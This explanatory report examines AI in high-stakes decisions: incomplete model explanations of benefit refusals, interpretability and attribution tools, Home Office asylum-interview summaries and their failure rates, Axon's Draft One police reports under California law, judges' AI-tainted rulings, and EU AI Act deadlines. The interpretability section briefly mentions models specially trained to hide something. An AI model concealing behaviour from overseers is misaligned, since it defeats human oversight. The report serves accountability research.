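Even a true reason may be of little use to the affected person. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The rules exclude anyone who has net assets over $100,000 or owns a suitable home. The family fails on both counts, but the model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

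Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including American rules on food assistance, housing and student aid. Exact rules made each decision, and the model only explained it. When several rules independently require refusal, a single reason helps the applicant only if changing the facts it cites would satisfy all of them. Among explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% included nothing the applicant could change to reverse the decision. The most capable models did much better, naming facts that could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of cases with more than one reason. The test cases do not reflect how often refusals rest on several rules in practice.

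Asking whether the stated reasons were correct barely helped detect this problem, because the reasons usually were correct. A strong model could detect it when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Prompting a model to list every rule behind the refusal also helped. A benefit agency whose rules run as a program could take that list from the program and use the language model only to put it into plain English.

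### Feature attribution and interpretability tools

Feature attribution scores each part of a text for its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several methods. One deletes or replaces a word and measures how the output changes. For example, if removing the claimant's nationality cuts the chance of refusal from 45% to 30%, nationality scores 15 points. Another calculates how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word inside the model. A third fits a simple, readable model to the language model's behaviour on similar inputs.

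Scoring words by deleting them one at a time misses combined effects. Suppose the file gives both the claimant's nationality and her country of birth, and either one is enough to raise the chance of refusal by 15 points. Deleting one leaves the other in place, so each scores zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by adding the items in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Whichever comes first adds 15 points and the other adds nothing, so each scores 7.5. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the length of the file, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample of orders. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that the computation required limits the use of such methods on the largest models.

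Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity rather than relying on its own explanation. Karvonen and colleagues tested three that had worked well in earlier studies, including one that describes this activity in ordinary language. An AI agent had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The earlier successes involved models specially trained to hide something, which may be easier to detect than an ordinary influence. The study did not test tools that change a model's internal activity, so it does not show whether those would help.

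For now, editing the case and running it again is the more dependable method, and it does not require access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues automated this method for about $1 to $2 per investigation. In one investigation, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed two of the code's parameters, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

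However, their software counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. The invented nationality effect would have counted as no effect. To detect discrimination of that size, an agency needs hundreds of runs per feature and the same version of the model that handled the claim. Simpson and colleagues saw results change within a month even though the model's name stayed the same. The version that recommended refusing a claim may no longer be available to test by the time the claimant's appeal is heard.

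## What happened when asylum caseworkers were given AI summaries?

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began testing language models in asylum casework in 2024. One tool summarises the applicant's interview, and another finds and summarises information about the applicant's country. The department measured how much time caseworkers saved, but it has not published how often they notice errors in the summaries. When its specialists checked 203 interview summaries after the national rollout, 45 failed.

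### Where the tools enter a claim

An asylum claim has four main stages. After a screening interview, the applicant explains in a longer, "substantive" interview why they fear persecution. A caseworker then decides the claim, and an applicant who is refused can usually appeal to a tribunal. The caseworker has to consider both the applicant's account and conditions in the country they fled.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of the applicant's substantive interview, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short document for the caseworker. When a caseworker types in a question about conditions in the applicant's country, the Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country notes. Caseworkers use this tool to prepare for the interview and to write the decision. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT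 in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions.

Neither tool recommends an outcome, but either can leave out something that affects it. Suppose a man tells his interviewer that police questioned him twice, and the summary mentions only one occasion. A caseworker who relies on the summary might treat a later reference to the second as an invention. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the country notes used by the search tool are themselves summaries, so a caseworker who checks the tool's answer against a note can still miss whatever the note left out.

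### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had each tool with colleagues who did not.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
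| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers recorded their own times. They spent 23 fewer minutes reviewing the transcript, a 32% reduction, which implies that the average review fell from about 72 minutes to 49.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions from both groups. It found that similar proportions met its standard and recorded no fault related to the tool. This result applies only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so it does not show how many of the removed summaries caseworkers would have recognised as faulty.

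The evaluation does not give the size of that sample, and the system behind it, Calibre, has produced unreliable figures. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, says inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and they could not reconcile the figures.

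Critics often cite the pilot's finding that 23% of users, about six of the 26 who answered the survey, were not fully confident in the summaries. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. A survey after the second phase received six replies, which the Home Office excluded.

None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people can follow a system without realising it.

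The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left out source references to keep the pilot technically simpler. The Home Office recommended addressing such limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely in the early stages and evaluating them fully afterwards.

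### What specialists found after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got access to the policy search tool in July 2025, and the summarisation tool followed in April 2026. That month an MP asked what the Home Office knew about the tools' error rates. The minister replied by referring to the methods used in the pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Most of what has emerged since comes from written parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests, which Open Rights Group collected over six months.

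Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries in what Open Rights Group calls dip sampling. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, or 22%. The other 19 are in neither group. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that those 30 are 15% of the whole sample, so the failure rate depends on which review one trusts. It isn't clear from these counts whether the specialists chose cases at random, so neither rate necessarily holds for all summaries.

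The Home Office says that specialists score each summary on five criteria and fail it if they consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Illingworth points out that specialists cannot fail a summary for low relevance alone. The summary that mentions only one police interview could therefore pass if the specialist considered it useful, because everything in it is consistent with the transcript.

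Open Rights Group describes both failure rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The rates are only loosely comparable, because the pilot counted missing information as a fault in itself and the later check counts unhelpfulness instead, so the tool may not have become worse. However, specialists no longer screen every summary before a caseworker reads it.

Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate assumes one for each of about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month for four months. That total looks high. Tuckett reports that the Home Office had brought the number of cases awaiting a decision below 50,000 by November 2025, though new claims keep arriving. If the tool had produced only 20,000 summaries, specialists would still have checked about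 1% of them.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if there were only 5,000 summaries, a 15% fault rate would mean 750 faulty ones. Caseworkers may have noticed many of these without reporting them, but the Home Office can't tell from the inbox which ones were noticed and which were missed.

The search tool has had less scrutiny. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* described specialist testing of the tool as continuing, but by August 2026 the minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped. Tuckett had found the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". His inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with those cases.

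The national figures also show little sign of the pilots' time savings. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing or the mix of claims could explain this, so the figures do not show that the tool slowed caseworkers down.

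### What applicants can see and correct

An applicant or their lawyer can obtain the transcript and audio recording of the interview and can correct the transcript, but they cannot see the summary. The Home Office does not tell applicants that a model wrote one. Its reason is that the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript.

The applicant can therefore correct the source record but not the model-generated facts that the caseworker reads alongside it. The man whom police questioned twice could confirm that the transcript is accurate, and the summary could still mention only one occasion. He is also the person most likely to notice the omission.

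If the claim fails, the applicant receives a written decision and can appeal. If the letter says that police questioned him once, when he had described two occasions, he can show the tribunal the transcript. But if the letter doesn't mention the second occasion, he cannot tell whether the caseworker disbelieved him, thought it unimportant or never read that page. The tribunal can change the result, but neither he nor the judge has reason to ask for an AI summary they don't know about.

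The public can find out little more. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publicly register the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. The Home Office has one entry on the register, for a system that sorts visitor visa applications, and none for either asylum tool. It says that development began before the standard became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Illingworth notes that other public bodies, including the schools inspectorate and the prosecution service, have already listed tools that summarise documents.

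The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt that tells the model how to summarise an interview, citing cyber security and possible abuse. It has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, and referred to the pilots in explaining why. The Playbook came out in February 2025, after the pilots but before either rollout.

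### The March 2026 legal opinion

Open Rights Group commissioned three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, to assess the tools. Their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, came out in March 2026, before the summarisation tool's national rollout and the later sampling. It identifies seven duties that the Home Office may be breaching.

| Duty | Why the barristers doubt that the Home Office meets it |
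|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | It does not tell applicants about the tools or show them the summaries |
| Making reasonable inquiries (the *Tameside* duty) | It does not appear to have adequately assessed accuracy, bias, effects on decisions or alternatives to AI |
| Considering all relevant material | Caseworkers may rely on a summary that leaves out part of the evidence |
| Avoiding material errors of fact | Some summaries are wrong, and there are too few safeguards to catch the errors |
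| Data protection | Applicants cannot correct inaccurate personal data in a summary they never see |
| Rigorous assessment of the risk of torture or inhuman treatment (Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights) | Caseworkers could overlook facts about that risk |
| Considering the effects on equality | It has not published its equality assessments |

The barristers' firmest conclusion about current practice is that failing to tell applicants about the tools is likely to be unlawful on grounds of procedural fairness, because mistakes have such grave consequences and applicants are well placed to correct them. Most of the other findings are conditional. For example, using the tools would breach Article 3 only if they created a risk of overlooked or inaccurate facts without adequate safeguards. The Home Office states that its assessments show it complies with equality law, but the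 barristers could not check this.

They also reject some possible criticisms. They saw no sign that caseworkers were handing their decisions over to the tools, and they do not consider AI necessarily incompatible with Article 3. In their view, a caseworker who uses a summary does not breach the duty to consider relevant evidence if they still properly consider all the source material. This is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, but it shows that much of the dispute depends on whether caseworkers read the transcripts.

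### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

Ministers have told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a Home Office spokesperson said in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the AI tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson added that the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

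Illingworth replies that caseworkers would otherwise have spent the 23 minutes saved on the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. Allen, Masters and Jackson similarly doubt that the tools could save time if caseworkers had to check every summary against the full record.

That inference is reasonable but not certain. A person who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping any of it, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. Many caseworkers may also have heard the account in person. In the inspector's survey, 73% said they often or always used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same caseworker normally conducts the interview and decides the claim. A caseworker who remembers the interview could notice if the summary left something out.

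The barristers recommend software that makes caseworkers open the source material and keeps an audit trail of each step. The audit trail would show whether a caseworker had opened the transcript, though not whether they had read it carefully. The Home Office's routine quality checks currently cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted with the claim, but they do not cover the summary. Alsherif and Deen also report that caseworkers have no duty to verify a summary against the transcript. Even caseworkers who read both may not compare them, especially if they read the summary first and expect the transcript to match it.

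The borders inspector could examine the tools independently, but no independent inspection had taken place by October 2026. The inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year, though it would not confirm which ones it was considering.

### Which conditions for useful review were met

Caseworkers have access to the source record and the authority to reach their own decision. They also write the decision themselves, so they can correct a mistake without going through the model. A caseworker who knows that police questioned the man twice can write that in the letter. In these respects, the Home Office's arrangement is better than one in which an official can only approve or reject a model's recommendation.

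Time pressure is a more serious problem. Tuckett surveyed caseworkers in July 2025, and 84% of respondents said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality, while 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The Home Office raised productivity targets that month, although no core unit was meeting its quality target. The survey predates the summarisation tool's national rollout, so conditions may have changed. If they have not, caseworkers could easily use the 23 minutes saved per transcript to handle more cases instead of checking more carefully.

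Caseworkers' competence is also in doubt. The inspector found that the Home Office had recruited over 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, such as analysing evidence. In the year or so to May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. About 44% of those who answered the survey had received no mentoring. Many caseworkers may therefore leave before they learn which facts a summary should contain.

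The Home Office has published no evidence that it keeps each summary with the claim or records what the caseworker did with it. An appeal tribunal could compare the refusal letter with the transcript and find that the letter left out the second police interview. Without the summary, the tribunal could not tell whether the model had omitted the interview or the caseworker had read about it and ignored it.

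## What happens when officials sign text that a model drafted?

Home Office caseworkers write their own decisions after reading a model's summary. Some American police officers instead sign reports that a model drafted. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after their staff's use of AI introduced errors. A signature makes someone answerable for a document, but it does not prove that the person checked it. To find out whether they did, a reviewing body needs the model's draft and the source record.

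### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads automatically, software transcribes it, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of between 200 and 800 words.
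3. The software suggests details that the transcript seems to lack. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
4. A language model combines the transcript and the officer's additions into a narrative. The officer can discard it or insert it into the report and edit it.
5. The officer types their name under an acknowledgement, then submits the report or copies the text into another records system.

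The model works only from the transcript, so the draft will omit a knife on a table unless somebody mentioned it. Where the transcript lacks necessary information, the draft contains an "[INSERT]" marker. The officer must remove the marker before submitting the report, but can delete it without adding the missing information.

In the default acknowledgement, the officer states that they reviewed the report in detail, believe it accurately reflects what they remember, and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can change this wording.

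A department can turn on two further checks. One adds absurd sentences that the officer has to delete, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. An officer could pass both without playing the recording, because the absurd sentences are easy to spot and rearranging words counts as changing them. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that most agencies did not want the absurd sentences.

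By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest. Departments can lift these limits, and Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that most of the agencies then using the tool had enabled it for all incidents.

Officers have good access to the source record, since the recording and its transcript appear beside the draft. They were usually at the scene too. However, when a department creates a new type of user account, the default settings let users generate drafts from transcripts but not play the footage.

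### The missing drafts

When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One in July 2025, the software did not keep the model's draft after an officer copied the text into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices".

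EFF gives the example of a report that describes a threatening gesture. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the officer added the gesture or the model inferred it from the audio. A report might also make a suspect appear to have confessed when he said "yeah" only to show that he was listening.

Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every version either. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas Draft One adds a second. EFF's argument is stronger, because a model's draft shows what the officer was given to check, while an officer's own discarded wording shows only that the officer changed their mind.

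Departments also struggled to list the reports that had involved the tool, because they could look up only one officer or one report at a time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not search for such reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months only because each contained a standard disclosure. Axon itself tracked which reports used Draft One, and it exported the data for a Colorado department that asked. The problem has since eased; Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers every user in a department.

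In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon answered the criticism by pointing to "mandatory human decision-making at crucial points" and to transparency about the tool's use. In another response, Axon described safeguards that make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage". Neither passage addresses EFF's main complaint, because a notice can show that an officer used AI without showing which statements the AI wrote.

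### What California now requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, as Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* records, and the law took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, imposes four main duties on police departments:

- **Notice.** The report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
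- **Signature.** The officer must verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct".
- **First draft.** The department must keep the first version that the AI produced for as long as it keeps the report.
- **Audit trail.** The department must record who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

The required signature commits the officer to more than Axon's default acknowledgement, in which the officer states only that they believe the report matches their recollection. A Californian department that relied on the default wording would probably not comply with the law. Only the signed report legally counts as the officer's statement, which presumably stops a defence lawyer from treating the model's draft as the officer's earlier account.

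An early 2025 version of the bill, published by the California Legislature, would have required departments to keep every draft and the software to keep every change. By July, the bill required departments to keep only the first draft, but the audit trail still had to name anyone who changed the report. The enacted law dropped the requirement to name them, so it does not require any record when a supervisor rewrites a sentence before the department files the report.

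The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which opposed the bill, considered the signed version an improvement. KVPR (2025), a California radio station, quotes the association's president as saying that keeping every version would have burdened short-staffed forces and created broad liability. The association had also objected that the law might cover spell-checkers. That worry looks misplaced, because the law applies to systems that write narratives from recordings or from an officer's dictation. Its objection that the notice would make courts distrust a report even if the officer had used AI only to correct grammar is more reasonable, since the notice's wording is the same whether the model wrote one sentence or the whole report.

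Legislators also read that the bill would require almost no new work. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524* (2025), quotes the bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, as saying that everything the bill required "is available within the Draft One software" and that departments would only have to adjust their settings. The September analysis for the full Assembly, Zur's *SB 524* (2025), quotes the same claim. The claim was wrong at the time, because Draft One did not save drafts under any setting.

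Axon later changed the product in response to new legislation. Its guide describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that keeps the model's original draft but is off by default. A department that turns it on can apparently meet the enacted law's requirements for the first draft and the audit trail. The department still could not meet the July version of the bill through Draft One alone, because Axon does not save edited versions and its guide lists no Draft One log entry that names the person who edited the text.

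Another setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the related footage. This could break California law, which requires departments to keep the draft for as long as the report. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than footage to leave this setting off.

### Comparing the draft with the signed report

Suppose an officer stops a driver and uses Draft One to write the report. This example is invented.

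| Model's first draft | Signed report |
|---|---|
| "The driver said he had drunk two beers." | "The driver said he had drunk two beers. His eyes were bloodshot." |
| "The driver admitted running the red light." | "The driver admitted running the red light." |

The first line shows that somebody added the detail about bloodshot eyes after the model finished its draft. The driver's lawyer can ask the officer about it and check it against the video. The comparison does not show whether the detail is true, or whether the officer or a supervisor added it.

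The second line shows that the model wrote the admission and nobody changed it. Suppose that on the recording the officer says, "You ran that light, and I need to see your licence," and the driver says "yeah" and hands it over. The admission would then be doubtful, but neither text would show this. The sentence would look the same whether the officer checked it against the recording, skimmed it or never read it. Finding an error that the officer left in requires the recording.

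Comparing the saved draft with the final report can also mislead. If the officer had typed "eyes bloodshot" in the notes box before requesting the draft, the model would have included the phrase, and it would look like the model's work. Axon logs that an officer supplied notes but does not keep the notes, so EFF was too optimistic when it wrote that the saved draft would let judges and defence lawyers readily see who wrote which parts of a report. EFF has also warned that an officer caught lying could blame the AI. If the false statement began in the officer's notes, the saved draft would seem to support that excuse.

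Comparing many reports could also reveal recurring faults in the drafts, as it could with benefit summaries. If officers rarely change the drafts, the department should check some reports against the recordings. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a planned feature that learns each agency's preferred style from its officers' common edits. A department could study the same edits for factual corrections, but SB 524 does not require this.

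The law also does not require prosecutors to give the draft to the defence. But the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires them to disclose information that suggests a defendant may not be guilty. Stanley asks whether this covers the model's draft. It might if the draft contradicts the signed report on an important point, but it would be harder to argue that the rule covers a draft that matches the report.

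Many defendants will never get that far. The driver, for example, might plead guilty before anyone plays the recording. Ferguson notes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that plea bargains settle more than 95% of criminal cases, and that in minor cases the police report may be the basis for everything from the charge to the sentence.

### Utah and other places

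Utah passed a law before California did, but it requires less. According to EFF, Utah's SB 180 requires a notice that the report contains AI-generated content, and the officer must certify that they checked its accuracy. It has no equivalent of California's rule on first drafts. In the invented traffic stop, a Utah court would know that AI had helped with the report but might be unable to find out that the bloodshot eyes were added later. In December 2025, EFF expected many more states to regulate or ban AI-written police reports during 2026.

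Prosecutors can reject AI-assisted police reports without a new law. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative written with AI assistance. That policy depends on officers admitting that they used AI. Ferguson reports that some police chiefs did not know which of their reports came from Draft One, because officers had pasted in the text and presented it as their own. Departments in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off the default disclosures.

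### Can a draft change what the officer remembers?

Stanley argues that even an accurate draft can damage evidence. An officer's memory and a camera's recording are separate accounts of an incident, and each contains details the other lacks. The officer may have noticed that someone looked frightened while the camera was pointing elsewhere. But memory is malleable, and an officer who reads a draft based on the recording may forget such details or come to remember ones they never noticed. The court then has the recording and a summary of it, instead of two independent accounts.

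The draft could also give an officer an excuse for an illegal search. Suppose an officer searches a car without legal grounds, and the microphone picks up a remark about drugs that the officer did not hear. The remark appears in the draft, and the officer may come to rely on it as the reason for the search. Stanley also cites Ferguson's argument that having to write down their reasons reminds officers of the limits on their power.

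Stanley bases the point about memory on general knowledge of how memory works, not on a study of officers who read AI drafts. The objection also applies to an officer who watches the footage before writing a report by hand. But it does expose a weakness in Axon's default acknowledgement, because officers vouch for a report by comparing it with a recollection that the draft may already have altered.

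Police users have defended the tools on other grounds. Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, said that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard; it's not creating evidence". The committee replied that a model infers as well as transcribes. It cited a doctor's account of an AI tool that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

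A draft can be false even when it is based on words the microphone picked up. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The department's Sergeant Keel, quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), said the incident taught officers that correcting the reports is important, and that the software saves him six to eight hours a week. He may save that time, but a randomised trial in one police department found that officers with Draft One wrote reports no faster than colleagues without it.

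These replies address accuracy and time but not memory. Axon comes closer to addressing memory when it encourages officers to describe aloud what they see and decide during an incident, which records their perceptions before any draft can affect them. However, when an officer says "he's reaching for something" on camera, that statement also influences the draft, whether or not it is true.

Stanley suggests that officers instead dictate their own account for a computer to transcribe, and that departments keep the audio. Draft One can produce a report from dictation alone, but Axon does not store the dictation, so nobody could later compare the officer's words with the model's version.

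### The withdrawn court orders

Law clerks and interns often draft the documents that judges sign, and these can take effect at once. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed the rulings.

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued his ruling on 30 June, in a case investors brought against the company CorMedix. According to Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, defence lawyers found two quotations attributed to the defendants that did not appear in the cited sources. The ruling also attributed other quotations to court decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. The lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, and Neals had the ruling removed the next day.

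On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. Wingate replaced the order three days later.

In October, both judges responded to Grassley's questions about how the errors occurred. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant, and called the cause "a lapse in human oversight". Both described several levels of review that drafts normally pass through and said these drafts had reached the public docket without that review. Neither said whether he had read the draft before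 it went out under his name.

The judges' signatures gave the orders legal force and made clear who had to answer for them, but did not show that the usual review had taken place. An officer's signature on a police report has the same limits, but the errors in these orders were easier to discover. The orders were public, and anyone could look up the cited cases. The defendants in the New Jersey case also knew what they had and had not said, and had lawyers with a reason to check.

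Grassley asked the judges to put the faulty rulings back on the docket to preserve a transparent history. Both declined because, they said, people might rely on the faulty rulings. The court clerks kept copies, and litigants had attached both rulings to their filings, so the texts could still be compared with their replacements. Grassley also complained that Neals's new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote in the new opinion that acknowledged the withdrawn draft.

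### New rules for judges and their staff

Neals turned his spoken ban on using generative AI for research and drafting into a written one. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology. A more immediate weakness is that a written ban, though clearer, does not help anyone detect violations, and the intern had already broken both the judge's rule and the law school's. Neals also wrote that he had strengthened his review process, but gave no details.

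Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. Staff must also attach printouts of the cases the draft cites. The printouts let him check whether a quotation from a court is real, and they are evidence that someone looked the case up. They would not reveal an invented allegation about one of the parties, which the second clerk would have to catch by checking the draft against the case file.

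The federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, shortly after the two rulings. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance advises judges and staff not to delegate decisions to AI and to verify everything it produces. Under the guidance, anyone who uses AI or approves its use remains accountable for the resulting work. It recommends that judges and staff consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but does not require disclosure.

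New York's state courts adopted an interim policy on AI use on 10 October 2025. It covers judges and other staff, including court work they do on their own devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025). Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, a judge explains in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*. A survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), found that one in three permitted AI use in their chambers and one in four had no official policy. More than 60% had used an AI tool for court work at least once, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026).

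In August 2025, the judiciary proposed Rule 707, a rule of evidence for machine-generated opinions that a party presents at trial without an expert witness, so it would not govern how judges draft their rulings. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's rulemaking on AI. Where no local rule requires disclosure, a litigant may learn that a model helped write a ruling only if errors in the text reveal it.

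## What do laws require organisations to record, disclose and explain?

Some laws regulate AI in high-stakes decisions across many professions. The European Union's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties, but most of the relevant ones do not apply until December 2027. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and gives people a way to see and correct what a model wrote about them. Laws in the UK, the United States and South Korea mostly concern the final decision and the reasons for it.

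### Which AI Act duties apply now

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

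| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general application date, which includes the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products |
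| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Some recent papers are wrong or out of date about when the duties apply. *TRACE* (2026), an October paper on explainability, presents the duties on transparency and human oversight as if they already applied. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, which appeared in May, gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, which was the legal date at the time.

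Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late. The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and standards are supposed to turn such phrases into requirements a provider can test. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duty it covers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The post also reported that most member states were not on track to appoint their regulators by the August 2026 deadline.

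The European Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time.

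### Keeping records

From December 2027, the provider of an Annex III system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and keep it available to regulators for ten years afterwards. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. It describes the system as a whole, so it would not include what the model wrote about a particular benefit claimant.

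Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the law defines what these logs must contain mainly by their purpose, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a result.

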